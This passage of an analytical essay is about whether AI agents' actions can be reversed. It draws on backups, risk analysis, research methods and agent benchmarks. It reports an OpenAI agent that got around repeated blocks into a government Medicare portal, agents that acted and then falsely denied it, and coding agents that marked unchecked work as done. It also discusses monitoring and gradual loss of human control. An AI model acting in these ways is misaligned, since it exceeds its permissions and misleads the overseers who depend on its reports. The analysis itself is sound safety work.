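| Average time to notice an error | Chance of recovery with 30-day backups | Chance of recovery with 90-day backups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 99.6% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 days | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 days | 75% | 99% |
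| 45 days | 46% | 86% |

Even if errors take an average of 10 days to find, some can go unnoticed until after the 30-day backups have expired. With the earlier figures, the expected loss is about $31 per action at a 94% recovery rate, compared with $5.50 at 99%.

A scheduled check avoids relying on chance. If the group compares the database with the instruments' original files every two weeks, it will find the altered measurements by day 14 and still have time to restore them. But if 5% of the agent's errors leave no sign that anyone would recognize, r can't exceed 0.95, even if the group keeps its backups forever.

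### Detection as part of risk

Engineers have long treated difficulty of detection as part of risk. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in the late 1940s and carmakers later adopted, a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail. The team usually rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number of up to 1,000.

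The electrolyte group might rate the silent replacement of measurements 6 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 9 for detection, for a product of 216. A crash that wiped the database might get 8, 4 and 1, for a product of 32, because everyone would notice it within minutes. The silent replacement ranks higher even though it is less severe. The expected-loss formula can give the same ranking, since an error that people rarely notice has a low r.

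In manufacturing, the detection rating usually concerns whether the maker will catch a fault before the product reaches a customer. For an agent that has already acted, it should concern whether someone will catch the error before the recovery window ends. An error that typically takes 45 days to find deserves a poor rating if the backups last 30 days and a better one if they last 90.

Multiplying the ratings is also crude because they are ranks. An 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4, and a rare fatal fault can get the same score as a frequent nuisance. In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the risk priority number with a table that puts severity first. The method also requires the team to list failures in advance, which is hard for an open-ended system. It is easier to list the effects that would matter, such as altered measurements, than everything the agent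 might do to cause them.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked, found a way around the blocks, then read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament into a timeline that shows how long it took people to find out.

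| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
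| September 24 | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

The effects on the portal were fairly well contained. The Prime Minister of Australia said that it held non-sensitive statistics and that the available evidence showed no wider compromise of the agency's network. The harm was small largely because the server held nothing very sensitive, so OpenAI deserves little credit. Its agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models and got from a research task into someone else's server. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the June incidents affected four agencies in all.

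Detection and reporting went much worse. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the records existed but nobody had looked at the relevant ones in time. The company then took at least 29 days to tell the agency. It wrote to an address for security tips from the public, where the email sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

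OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had deleted data, taken personal information or kept a way back in. The company described what the agent wrote as a small test file, which the agency can delete. Nobody can undo the reading of non-public files, though anyone holding copies can destroy them. The delay mattered most for the weakness in the portal, which the agency could have fixed at any time if it had known about it. Until then, someone with worse intentions might have found it too.

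OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government for designing its incident processes for malicious attacks and not for novel incidents like this one, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

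A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but not the first 54 days, unless OpenAI also had to examine its agents' records sooner. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI also did not discover or disclose two other incidents, which it rated "critical", until months later. If an agent had corrupted a database whose backups were kept for 30 days, a delay of that length would have left no uncorrupted backup to restore.

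### What agents leave unchecked

Most of an agent's mistakes are less dramatic, and often the agent can best catch them early by checking its work before handing it back. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often a coding agent did this. They studied all 45 available sessions of Microsoft's VS Code Copilot in agent mode on Khan's workstation at Intel between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human message to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of these.

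They counted a code-editing episode as unverified if the agent ran no check after its last edit. Tests and builds counted as checks, and so did running the changed program or looking at the changed page in a browser. Their software labeled 25.1% of the episodes unverified. Khan then inspected 30 episodes with each label and judged 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" ones to be right. Correcting for both kinds of mistake gives

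0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234,

or about one episode in four, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%.

The agent also kept a to-do list. It marked 322 items as complete after editing files, 186 of them (58%) without running any check after the edit. Anyone who used the list to see what was finished would have been relying on unchecked claims for most of those items.

These figures come from one developer who audited his own sessions with one product. They also depend on what counts as a check: an early version of the software missed many informal checks and put the unverified share at 42%. The figures may overstate the problem, because the developer may have tested some of the code by hand, which the records wouldn't show, and unverified code may still be good. They could also understate it, because the software recorded that a check had run but not whether the code passed.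 Khan and Kumar K S call the study a pilot, and it is best read as evidence that the problem exists and isn't tiny. They point to AgentLens, a study of a different agent, which found missing checks or related faults in 10.7% of benchmark runs that passed.

They also found 292 cases in which one session read a file that an earlier session had written. The median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days, so a developer who reviewed unverified edits within a day or two would often have caught a mistake before another session could build on it. But the gaps clustered around hours as well as weeks, so in some cases even a prompt review would have been too late.

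*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that carry memories, permissions and unfinished commitments from one task to the next. It found more work on storing and retrieving this information than on governing it or recovering from errors in it, and it describes rollback as the rarest capability. According to the survey, existing benchmarks cannot score this governance, including whether an action can be reversed. An agent can get a perfect score on these benchmarks for recalling facts even if nobody could repair the damage caused by a bad one.

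Ding and colleagues propose a test that also scores how well an agent's stored information can be corrected and restored. Such a test seems overdue, because stored errors can take effect long after they are introduced. If someone plants a false instruction in an agent's memory, it may do nothing until weeks later, after the session that would explain it has ended.

### How reversible steps add up

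People can inspect every action and still miss a harm, because some harms appear only when many actions are taken together. Yet if every step in a series is reversible, the whole series should be too. If π₁ undoes the action a₁ and π₂ undoes a₂, then carrying out π₂ followed by π₁ undoes both, and the same holds for any number of steps. So when a long series turns out to be irreversible, people must have overlooked something when they judged the steps one at a time.

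People sometimes overlook that a long series of steps can be hard to reverse even when each step is easy to reverse on its own. If each undo works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of successfully undoing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Costs also add up, so a company that would pay $10 to reverse one change may refuse to pay $100,000 to reverse 10,000. The backup needed to reverse the earliest steps may also have expired before anyone notices a pattern.

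The electrolyte group may drop a promising solvent because of the altered measurements, choose another and design three months of experiments around it. Correcting the database takes a minute, but redoing the experiments may take another three months, and by then a competitor may have patented the solvent. If every two affected files lead to one more each week on average, one bad file becomes about 58 after ten weeks. As later work builds on the original error, the error gets harder to separate from good work, as it does when a rollback would also erase later edits.

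**Errors shared by many copies.** Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each of which makes one change a day with a 5% chance of error. If the errors are independent, there are about 50 a day, and a repair team that can fix 100 a day will keep up. If all the copies share the same weakness, there might instead be no errors on 95% of days and 1,000 on the other 5%. The average is still 50 a day, but if the recovery window is three days, the team can fix only 300 of the 1,000 in time. The shared error may also be harder to notice, because comparing the copies' work shows no disagreement.

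A company that gives an agent one bookkeeping task can take the task back the next day, because the bookkeeper still knows how to do it. After the company has handed over every task and gone two years without a bookkeeper, it can still switch the agent off, but nobody is left to do the work. Each handover looked reversible because people assumed the company would keep the skill needed to reverse it.

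Some evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so other changes at the centers may explain part of the drop. The loss might also be reversible through practice, but that would take longer than switching off the software.

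An organization can come to depend on an agent even if its staff still know how to do the work themselves. It may promise customers faster service, cut its budget or connect other systems to the agent's output. Switching the agent off then breaks those promises and stops those systems. The record of a single tool call doesn't show this dependence.

### Slow routes to catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applies similar reasoning to whole societies in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Most discussion of existential risk from AI concerns what she calls decisive risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

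In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights build up together, each making the others harder to deal with. People who no longer trust the news, for example, are harder to organize in an emergency. Cyberattacks on electricity grids then set off a collapse that no single earlier harm would have caused. She concludes that people who work on everyday harms from AI and those who work on existential risk are studying parts of the same problem, and that anyone looking for one catastrophic event will miss much of it.

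Societies also repair damage, so continuing harm need not lead to collapse. In a simple model where new damage of size x arrives each year and society repairs a share ρ of the outstanding damage, the total settles at x/ρ. With x = 1 and ρ = 0.1, it settles at 10, which a society that can withstand 15 can bear indefinitely. But if the damage also weakens the courts, newspapers and agencies that do the repairing, and ρ falls to 0.05, the total rises toward 20 and passes the limit of 15.

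Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on something like that fall in ρ. She gives plausible reasons to expect one, but a scenario can't show how likely the fall is or where the limit is. The argument is stronger as a reason to watch a society's capacity for repair than as a forecast.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a slow loss of human control that can happen without a final shock or a power-seeking AI system. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need gives people influence even where they have no vote. States that live off oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens, and often pay less attention to what their citizens want.

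If AI can replace people in most of these roles, competition will push companies and governments to use it. Each replacement may make sense for whoever makes it, and a company that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't. But as institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. The effects can also spread from one part of society to another, for instance when companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose their influence for good, because they would no longer have the economic or political power to win it back.

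Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could see this coming and still be unable to stop it, even if they still owned companies, voted in elections, and could ask trustworthy AI systems to warn them and help them respond. Voters may be unable to reverse a change they dislike if every competing country has adopted it, and laws protecting ownership depend on institutions that the change may weaken. This seems right, but it doesn't show that governments could never coordinate. They have sometimes limited technologies that gave each of them an advantage.

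AI may also not replace enough human work for the argument to apply. If people are still needed in many important roles, they keep much of the influence that being needed gives them. Still, a criterion that judges one action at a time could miss a gradual loss of influence. It would approve every replacement if each was authorized, harmless in itself and easy to reverse on the day it happened.

### Actions, sequences and deployments

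Reviewing each action works well when one action can do the damage, as with a payment or a published file, but not for failures like those of the vending machine that Anthropic had its Claude model run in 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them and ended the month with a loss. There was no single bad decision to catch, and a reviewer might reasonably have approved any one of the discounts.

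Gardhouse and colleagues think the European Union's AI Act assumes that regulators can define a system's limits at deployment and that its risks then stay fairly stable. They argue that rules built around separate models or systems are likely to miss risks that arise while an agent is working in the real world, and that intermittent oversight does not give regulators the tools to supervise agents and intervene when necessary.

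Judging a sequence of actions together would catch more harm than judging each action alone, including leaks of private data through several harmless-looking steps. But it is hard to decide where a sequence begins and ends. In the Intel study, only 4.5% of the links between sessions fell within ten minutes, and a monitor that examined each session separately would have missed every link. Following files and data from one task to the next works better than grouping actions by time, although it won't reveal that staff have forgotten how to do the work.

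To notice harm that builds up across many actions, someone has to judge the whole deployment, meaning all the copies of an agent, everything they have changed and the people who now rely on them. This is too slow and too coarse to stop a single bad payment, so a company needs to check risky actions individually and also keep a running total across the deployment.

One useful limit would be on the total amount of unreviewed work. Suppose an agent makes 50 changes a day, the staff can review 40, and each change becomes permanent after 30 days. The backlog grows by only 10 changes a day, but if the staff review changes in order, a change made on day t waits about t/4 days. Every change made after day 120 therefore becomes permanent before anyone reviews it. A company could prevent this by pausing the agent whenever the backlog reaches, say, 400 changes, or ten days of review.

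Companies could set limits on dependence in a similar way. A hospital might require its doctors to do a certain share of examinations without AI, and a company might run its payroll by hand for one month each year. If the staff can't manage, the company learns that it can no longer realistically switch off the agent, and it can retrain them before it needs to. These drills take time, and patients may get worse examinations if the AI is better than the doctors. Keeping the ability to work without AI won't justify these drawbacks for every task.

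Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary, because the danger rarely begins at exactly 400 changes. Users can also get around a limit by dividing the work among several agents or accounts, unless someone adds up the changes across all of them. And a limit inside one company doesn't prevent the society-wide effects that worry Kulveit and colleagues, since a thousand companies could each stay within their own limits while people as a whole lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence over the economy, culture and government, so that people could at least see the trend. Governments would then have to agree on how far that influence could fall before they acted, and they would have to act while they still had the power to.

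## Judging whether a new action can be reversed

Backups, spending caps and scheduled checks have to be in place before an agent acts, so somebody has to judge in advance what the action could affect. This is fairly easy when the group has seen the action many times, but harder when nobody has tried it, and an open-ended system is supposed to produce actions that nobody has tried.

A critic can therefore object that even if people no longer have to predict what the agent will do, they still have to predict the effects of its actions. When an action has no precedent, predicting its effects may be just as hard as predicting the action itself.

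### Forecasting a choice and bounding its effects

Supporters can answer that people need only a limit on the consequences, not an exact forecast, and that one limit can cover many different actions.

Suppose the electrolyte agent is about to mix reagents that nobody has combined before. If the laboratory stocks 200 reagents, the agent can choose among 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three, before counting different proportions and temperatures. Nobody could have predicted which mixture it would pick. But common high explosives release roughly 4 to 6 kilojoules per gram, so five grams of almost any mixture should release no more than about 30 kilojoules unless it burns in air. That is enough to bring about 90 milliliters of water to a boil. Released all at once, it could wreck a flimsy cabinet, but the group can buy a strong one without knowing the mixture.

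The objection is more convincing for toxicity, because limiting the volume of the product does not rule out a lethal dose. Lethal doses of known chemicals differ by a factor of more than a million. Unless the group keeps everyone away from the product, it has to estimate the toxicity from similar compounds, which is the kind of forecast it hoped to avoid.

Besides a limit, reversibility requires that the group have a way to undo every outcome that might occur. They have no way to undo the untried synthesis, because they don't know what they would be cleaning up. The backup lets them undo any edit the agent makes to the database, so nobody has to predict whether an edit will be reversible.

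The answer therefore works only where people can arrange beforehand to limit an action's effects or undo them. Elsewhere the objection still holds, and someone or something has to predict whether the action can be reversed.

### Learning from experience what can be undone

Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes that judging reversibility requires a working knowledge of an environment's physics, which a reinforcement learning agent normally lacks. Two older methods tried to make up for this by using the agent's own experience.

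In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The forward policy tries to do the task, and the reset policy tries to bring the robot back to where it started. The reset policy also learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q is the estimated probability that the robot could get back after the action. If Q(s, a) is below a threshold for the forward policy's next action, the program cancels that action before the robot takes it and hands control to the reset policy.

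In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as one trained in the usual way and performed better in the end.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has entered that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The program also can't distinguish between a state that is impossible to return from and one that this robot hasn't yet learned to return from. It stops trying after a set number of failed attempts.

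Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a simpler signal in the order of events. An intact vase always comes before its fragments, while a door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse. Their method has three steps:

1. Pick two observations from the same recorded run, not too far apart in time.
2. Shuffle them and train a classifier to tell which came first.
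3. If the classifier is nearly certain of the order, treat the change from the earlier to the later one as irreversible.

Let φ̄ be the estimated chance that the state before an action appears later in a run than the state after it. φ̄ is about 0.5 for a step the agent often takes in both directions, and near 0 for one it never reverses. Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that φ̄ ≥ φ/2, where φ is the true chance that the agent will return if it keeps behaving as it does now. A very low estimate therefore means the agent is unlikely to return.

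An action can have a low reversibility estimate because the agent rarely undoes it, even if the agent could. If the agent takes every available action with probability at least ρ, then an action that it could undo in K steps has an estimate of at least ρᴷ/2. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one push takes at least 17 moves to undo. For an agent that picks among four moves at random, the guaranteed minimum estimate is 0.25¹⁷/2, or about 3 in 100 billion, so the push could look irreversible even though it can be undone.

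In another test, an agent had to cross a lawn where every step spoiled some grass. With the classifier rejecting doubtful moves, the agent learned more slowly, but it learned to take the stone path and never spoiled any grass while learning. However, the classifier was itself trained on runs in which an agent wandered at random, and those runs must have spoiled plenty of grass, which would matter in a real garden though not in a simulation.

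Later projects reused the idea. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) used a reversibility classifier to decide when a robot should ask for help, and *Learning to Undo* (2025) combined rollback with an estimate of reversibility based on the order of events. Both methods still depend on experience with states similar to the one being judged.

Neither method would help much with the untried synthesis. A classifier trained on the laboratory's past reactions would learn that reagents never reappear after mixing, so it would classify every synthesis as irreversible. None of its training examples would show that this mixture, unlike the others, sets solid inside the pump.

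### Writing down the ways back

People can supply some of the knowledge that the agent lacks. Kang and colleagues took this approach in October 2026 with POLAR, which checks the tool calls of customer service agents before they go ahead. It works as follows:

1. A person writes down how each tool that changes something can be undone, using five relations. Another tool may reverse it exactly, the tool may reverse itself under a stated condition, or another tool may compensate for it at a loss. Alternatively, the tool may use something up for good or send something outside the system. Each entry has a weight w of at most 1 for how confident the person is.
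2. Before each call, POLAR works out the current state from the database and the calls already made.
3. It goes backward through the proposed calls, latest first, and looks for a way to undo each one.
4. It scores each undo step. An exact or conditional reversal scores w, or 0 if the condition doesn't hold. Compensation scores w(1 − ℓ), where ℓ stands for the loss. The last two relations score 0.
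5. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. POLAR blocks the call if this is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete way back.

If three undo steps score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81, the sequence takes the lowest score, 0.81, and the agent may proceed. If one of the calls also emails a certificate to a customer, the score falls to 0. This rule blocks a sequence that contains a single irreversible action, but it doesn't account for small losses that add up. A sequence of a hundred steps that each score 0.81 also scores 0.81, even if each step costs the customer a fee.

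Kang and colleagues tested POLAR in three simulated businesses with six models: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Nemotron Nano 9B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B. None of these models was near the frontier in late 2026. The reward, between 0 and 1, measures how often the agent completed its task correctly.

| Business | Models whose average reward rose | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
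| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Reward rose in only 8 of the 18 pairings of a model with a business. The two strongest models, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, lost reward in five of their six pairings. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are often what the customer asked for.

Even the gains are hard to interpret, because Kang and colleagues did not record whether each blocked call would have done harm. A higher reward therefore doesn't mean that POLAR prevented any. They also tried a version that accepted only exact reversals. The airline had none, so this version blocked almost every change. Its reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Benchmarks of this kind can reward doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, mention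 an agent that gave only empty responses and scored 38% on an earlier version of the same benchmark. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that searching for a way to reverse an action works better than a general reluctance to act.

POLAR also leaves the prediction to whoever writes the relations. If that person records that a cancellation undoes a booking but forgets that the booking notifies an outside partner, POLAR may approve a call that nobody can fully reverse. But someone else can read the relations and find the mistake, which is much harder with a trained classifier.

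### What current models notice

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what emails, payments and chemicals do, so it might be better than a hand-written list for judging new actions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents can identify when not to act, which is a similar ability.

The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should carry out one task and either refuse the other or ask a question about it, for instance because two records contradict each other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

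Liu and colleagues tested 17 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B
- **Anthropic:** Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7
- **Google:** Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- **Other developers:** MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but only 59.1% of those they should have declined.

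Some agents noticed the problem only after they had acted. Seven models canceled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking were contradictory. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 115 runs, or 2.6%, an agent went ahead and then claimed it hadn't. An apology would not have helped the stranded traveler, and a false claim would have made it harder for anyone to notice what had happened in time.

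Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that change something with tasks that only ask for information. A model that took reversibility into account ought to be more cautious about changing things, but the models refused about 63% of the tasks that change something and 62% of those that only ask for information. This is an imperfect test, because many changes are easy to undo and the benchmark did not separate those from the rest. Still, it gives no sign that reversibility affected whether the models refused.

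More information before acting would not have prevented most of these mistakes. In 74% of the failures where the problem became apparent only during the task, the agent had already seen the evidence in a tool's output.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested some models newer than these in late November 2026, on a stranger kind of irreversible action. In the test, an agent can read some records and then travel back in time once to change the past. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading a record can make a necessary change impossible.

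In one of Zhang's 60 small worlds, a dragon dance can go ahead only if someone loaded the golden dragon head onto a van. The agent can go back and load it. But if it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance the photo shows the head still in the hall, and then the agent can no longer load it. Looking first therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Half the worlds contain a record like this, which the agent should not read. In those worlds, an agent that played perfectly would succeed about 91% of the time.

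| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded | Read it when a note named what it would lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 81% |

The middle three models seem to have understood the rule. They played almost perfectly when reading had no side effects, and after reading the wrong record they usually recognized that the change was now impossible. But they didn't apply the rule before reading. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 worked out that it had a 60% chance if it traveled back at once, and that the record might rule out the change. It read the record anyway, which halved its chance.

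When the rules included a general reminder that reading can make some changes impossible, these three models made between a third and a half fewer harmful reads. Placing the same reminder under every record reduced the rates of harmful reads to between 1% and 6%, although it didn't identify the dangerous record. This is fairly encouraging, as it suggests that models sometimes fail to judge reversibility because they don't consider it. Zhang suggests attaching such reminders to each of an agent's tools but didn't test this, and mentions another benchmark in which similar hints had no measurable effect.

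These worlds are artificial, and they make it explicit that reading has consequences, which real tasks rarely do. Many of the same mistakes are possible in a laboratory, though. If the electrolyte group has one small sample of a new compound and a test uses it up, the agent may learn one property but lose the chance to measure the others. The case for waiting to learn more, which economists express as quasi-option value, rests on the assumption that learning doesn't itself rule out any options.

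### Traps

Learning theory explains why there is no guarantee that an agent can safely find out which actions are irreversible by trying them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It may miss the high rewards if it tries neither action, but it may be stuck with the low ones if it tries one.

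Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption. It considers "asymptotically optimal" agents, which must eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in any environment that a computer could simulate. This is a weak requirement, since an agent trapped in a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible there.

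Cohen and colleagues assumed that no course of action in the real environment brings almost perfect rewards forever. They then proved that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer seriously harm itself.

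The proof rests on the fact that such an agent can never stop trying things. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after 1,000 attempts. Everything it had seen would be consistent with a world in which attempt 1,001 brings perfect rewards forever. An agent guaranteed to do well in every possible world can't ignore that one, so it has to try again. If each attempt at something dangerous destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

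(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which approaches 0 as n grows. With ε = 0.001, it is below 1% after 5,000 attempts.

An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never start giving 1. At the start, trying the second button once is worth about 0.59 on average, so the agent should try it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so it does better to press the first button forever. This is sensible even though the second button might have started giving 1 at step 101.

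The theorem implies that if some mistakes are permanent and an agent can learn only by trial and error, no method can guarantee both that the agent will find the best course of action and that it will survive the search. Open-ended systems face this conflict more than most, because people value them for trying what nobody has tried. The theorem doesn't mean that any particular agent is doomed, since real systems don't run forever or consider every world a computer could simulate.

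### Asking someone who knows

An agent doesn't have to learn only by trial and error. Cohen and colleagues also designed one called Mentee, which leaves its exploring to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of handing over control falls to 0. The mentor doesn't have to be brilliant, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the disaster they are worried about.

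Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out how much help an agent needs. Let μₜ be the chance that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that it has avoided catastrophe so far, and let μₜᵐ be the same chance if it does what the mentor would do. Over T steps, the agent's regret is

R = μ₁ᵐμ₂ᵐ…μ_Tᵐ − μ₁μ₂…μ_T,

or how much less likely it is to survive than if it had always followed the mentor.

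Their first result is discouraging. In the worst case, if the agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions, its regret approaches 1 as T grows. It is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. To do better, the agent needs further assumptions:

- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss of safety is at most L times the distance between the two.
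- **The mentor's behavior is learnable.** The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn from in the absence of catastrophes.

Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm mostly takes the action it predicts the mentor would take. It asks for help occasionally at random, and whenever the situation is too different from any in which it has seen the mentor take that action. Both its regret and the share of decisions on which it asks for help then approach 0.

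They approach it slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million decisions, leaving out the constants and logarithms in the full formulas, that gives:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Regret term | Questions, as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
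| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

These are worst-case rates, so a real agent might do much better. But ten numbers are very few for describing a chemical reaction or the state of a company's records.

The 2024 paper covered only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent can often do by achieving nothing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn high rewards, in environments where an action may permanently rule out some of what was possible before. Nobody resets the agent, and it may never see the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues proved that its average performance still approaches the mentor's, while the share of decisions on which it asks for help approaches 0. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent in an unknown and unlimited environment where mistakes can be permanent.

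The first assumption can be hard to satisfy in chemistry. Methanol and ethanol differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms and are similar by most measures, but a small drink of methanol can blind someone. A very large L can account for this difference, but then the agent can infer almost nothing about one compound from its experience with another.

The mentor is a bigger problem, because the agent would ask one of the group's chemists about the untried synthesis, and that chemist has never made the mixture either. Even for existing software tools, one reviewer's classifications matched a registry's for only 75 of 148 tools. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, so if the chemist would make an irreversible mistake, the agent may make it too.

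In the theory, the agent asks what the mentor would do and then does that. A chemist who can't tell that an exotic mixture is dangerous may still be a safe guide, because the chemist would never think to make it. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about mentors who avoid dangerous sequences of actions merely because they are complicated and unfamiliar. But an agent that did only what the chemist would do would never have proposed the solvents that everyone had dismissed.

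In practice the group would want the agent to describe its own plan and ask for permission. The theorems don't cover this arrangement, though it keeps the new idea. The chemist now has to recognize a danger in an unfamiliar plan, which is the original prediction problem again. They can still reduce the risk by asking for a smaller volume or a stronger cabinet.

### Treating unknown actions as irreversible

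When neither the agent nor its mentor can tell whether an action is reversible, a natural rule is to assume it isn't. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme does this by putting unclassified tools in its most restrictive class. POLAR does much the same. It blocked 1,745 calls, 910 of them because it could not find a complete way to undo them.

The rule is easy to defend for an agent that does mostly routine work. With the earlier figures, the expected loss per action is about $5.50 if people can nearly always undo an error and $500 if they never can. Suppose that a person can review an unknown action for $20 and will catch any error. If a share v of unknown actions are irreversible, skipping the review costs

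5.50(1 − v) + 500v

on average. This exceeds 20 once v is above about 3%. So the rule pays for itself even if 97% of unknown actions turn out to be harmless, as long as the reviewer is reliable.

The time spent on review depends on how often the rule applies. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 tool calls a day and each review takes five minutes. If 2% of a bookkeeping agent's calls are unfamiliar, reviewing them takes less than two hours a day. If 60% of a research agent's calls are unfamiliar, reviewing them takes 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for about six people. Reviewers with that much to do will start approving calls without reading them, and the assumption that they catch every error will no longer hold.

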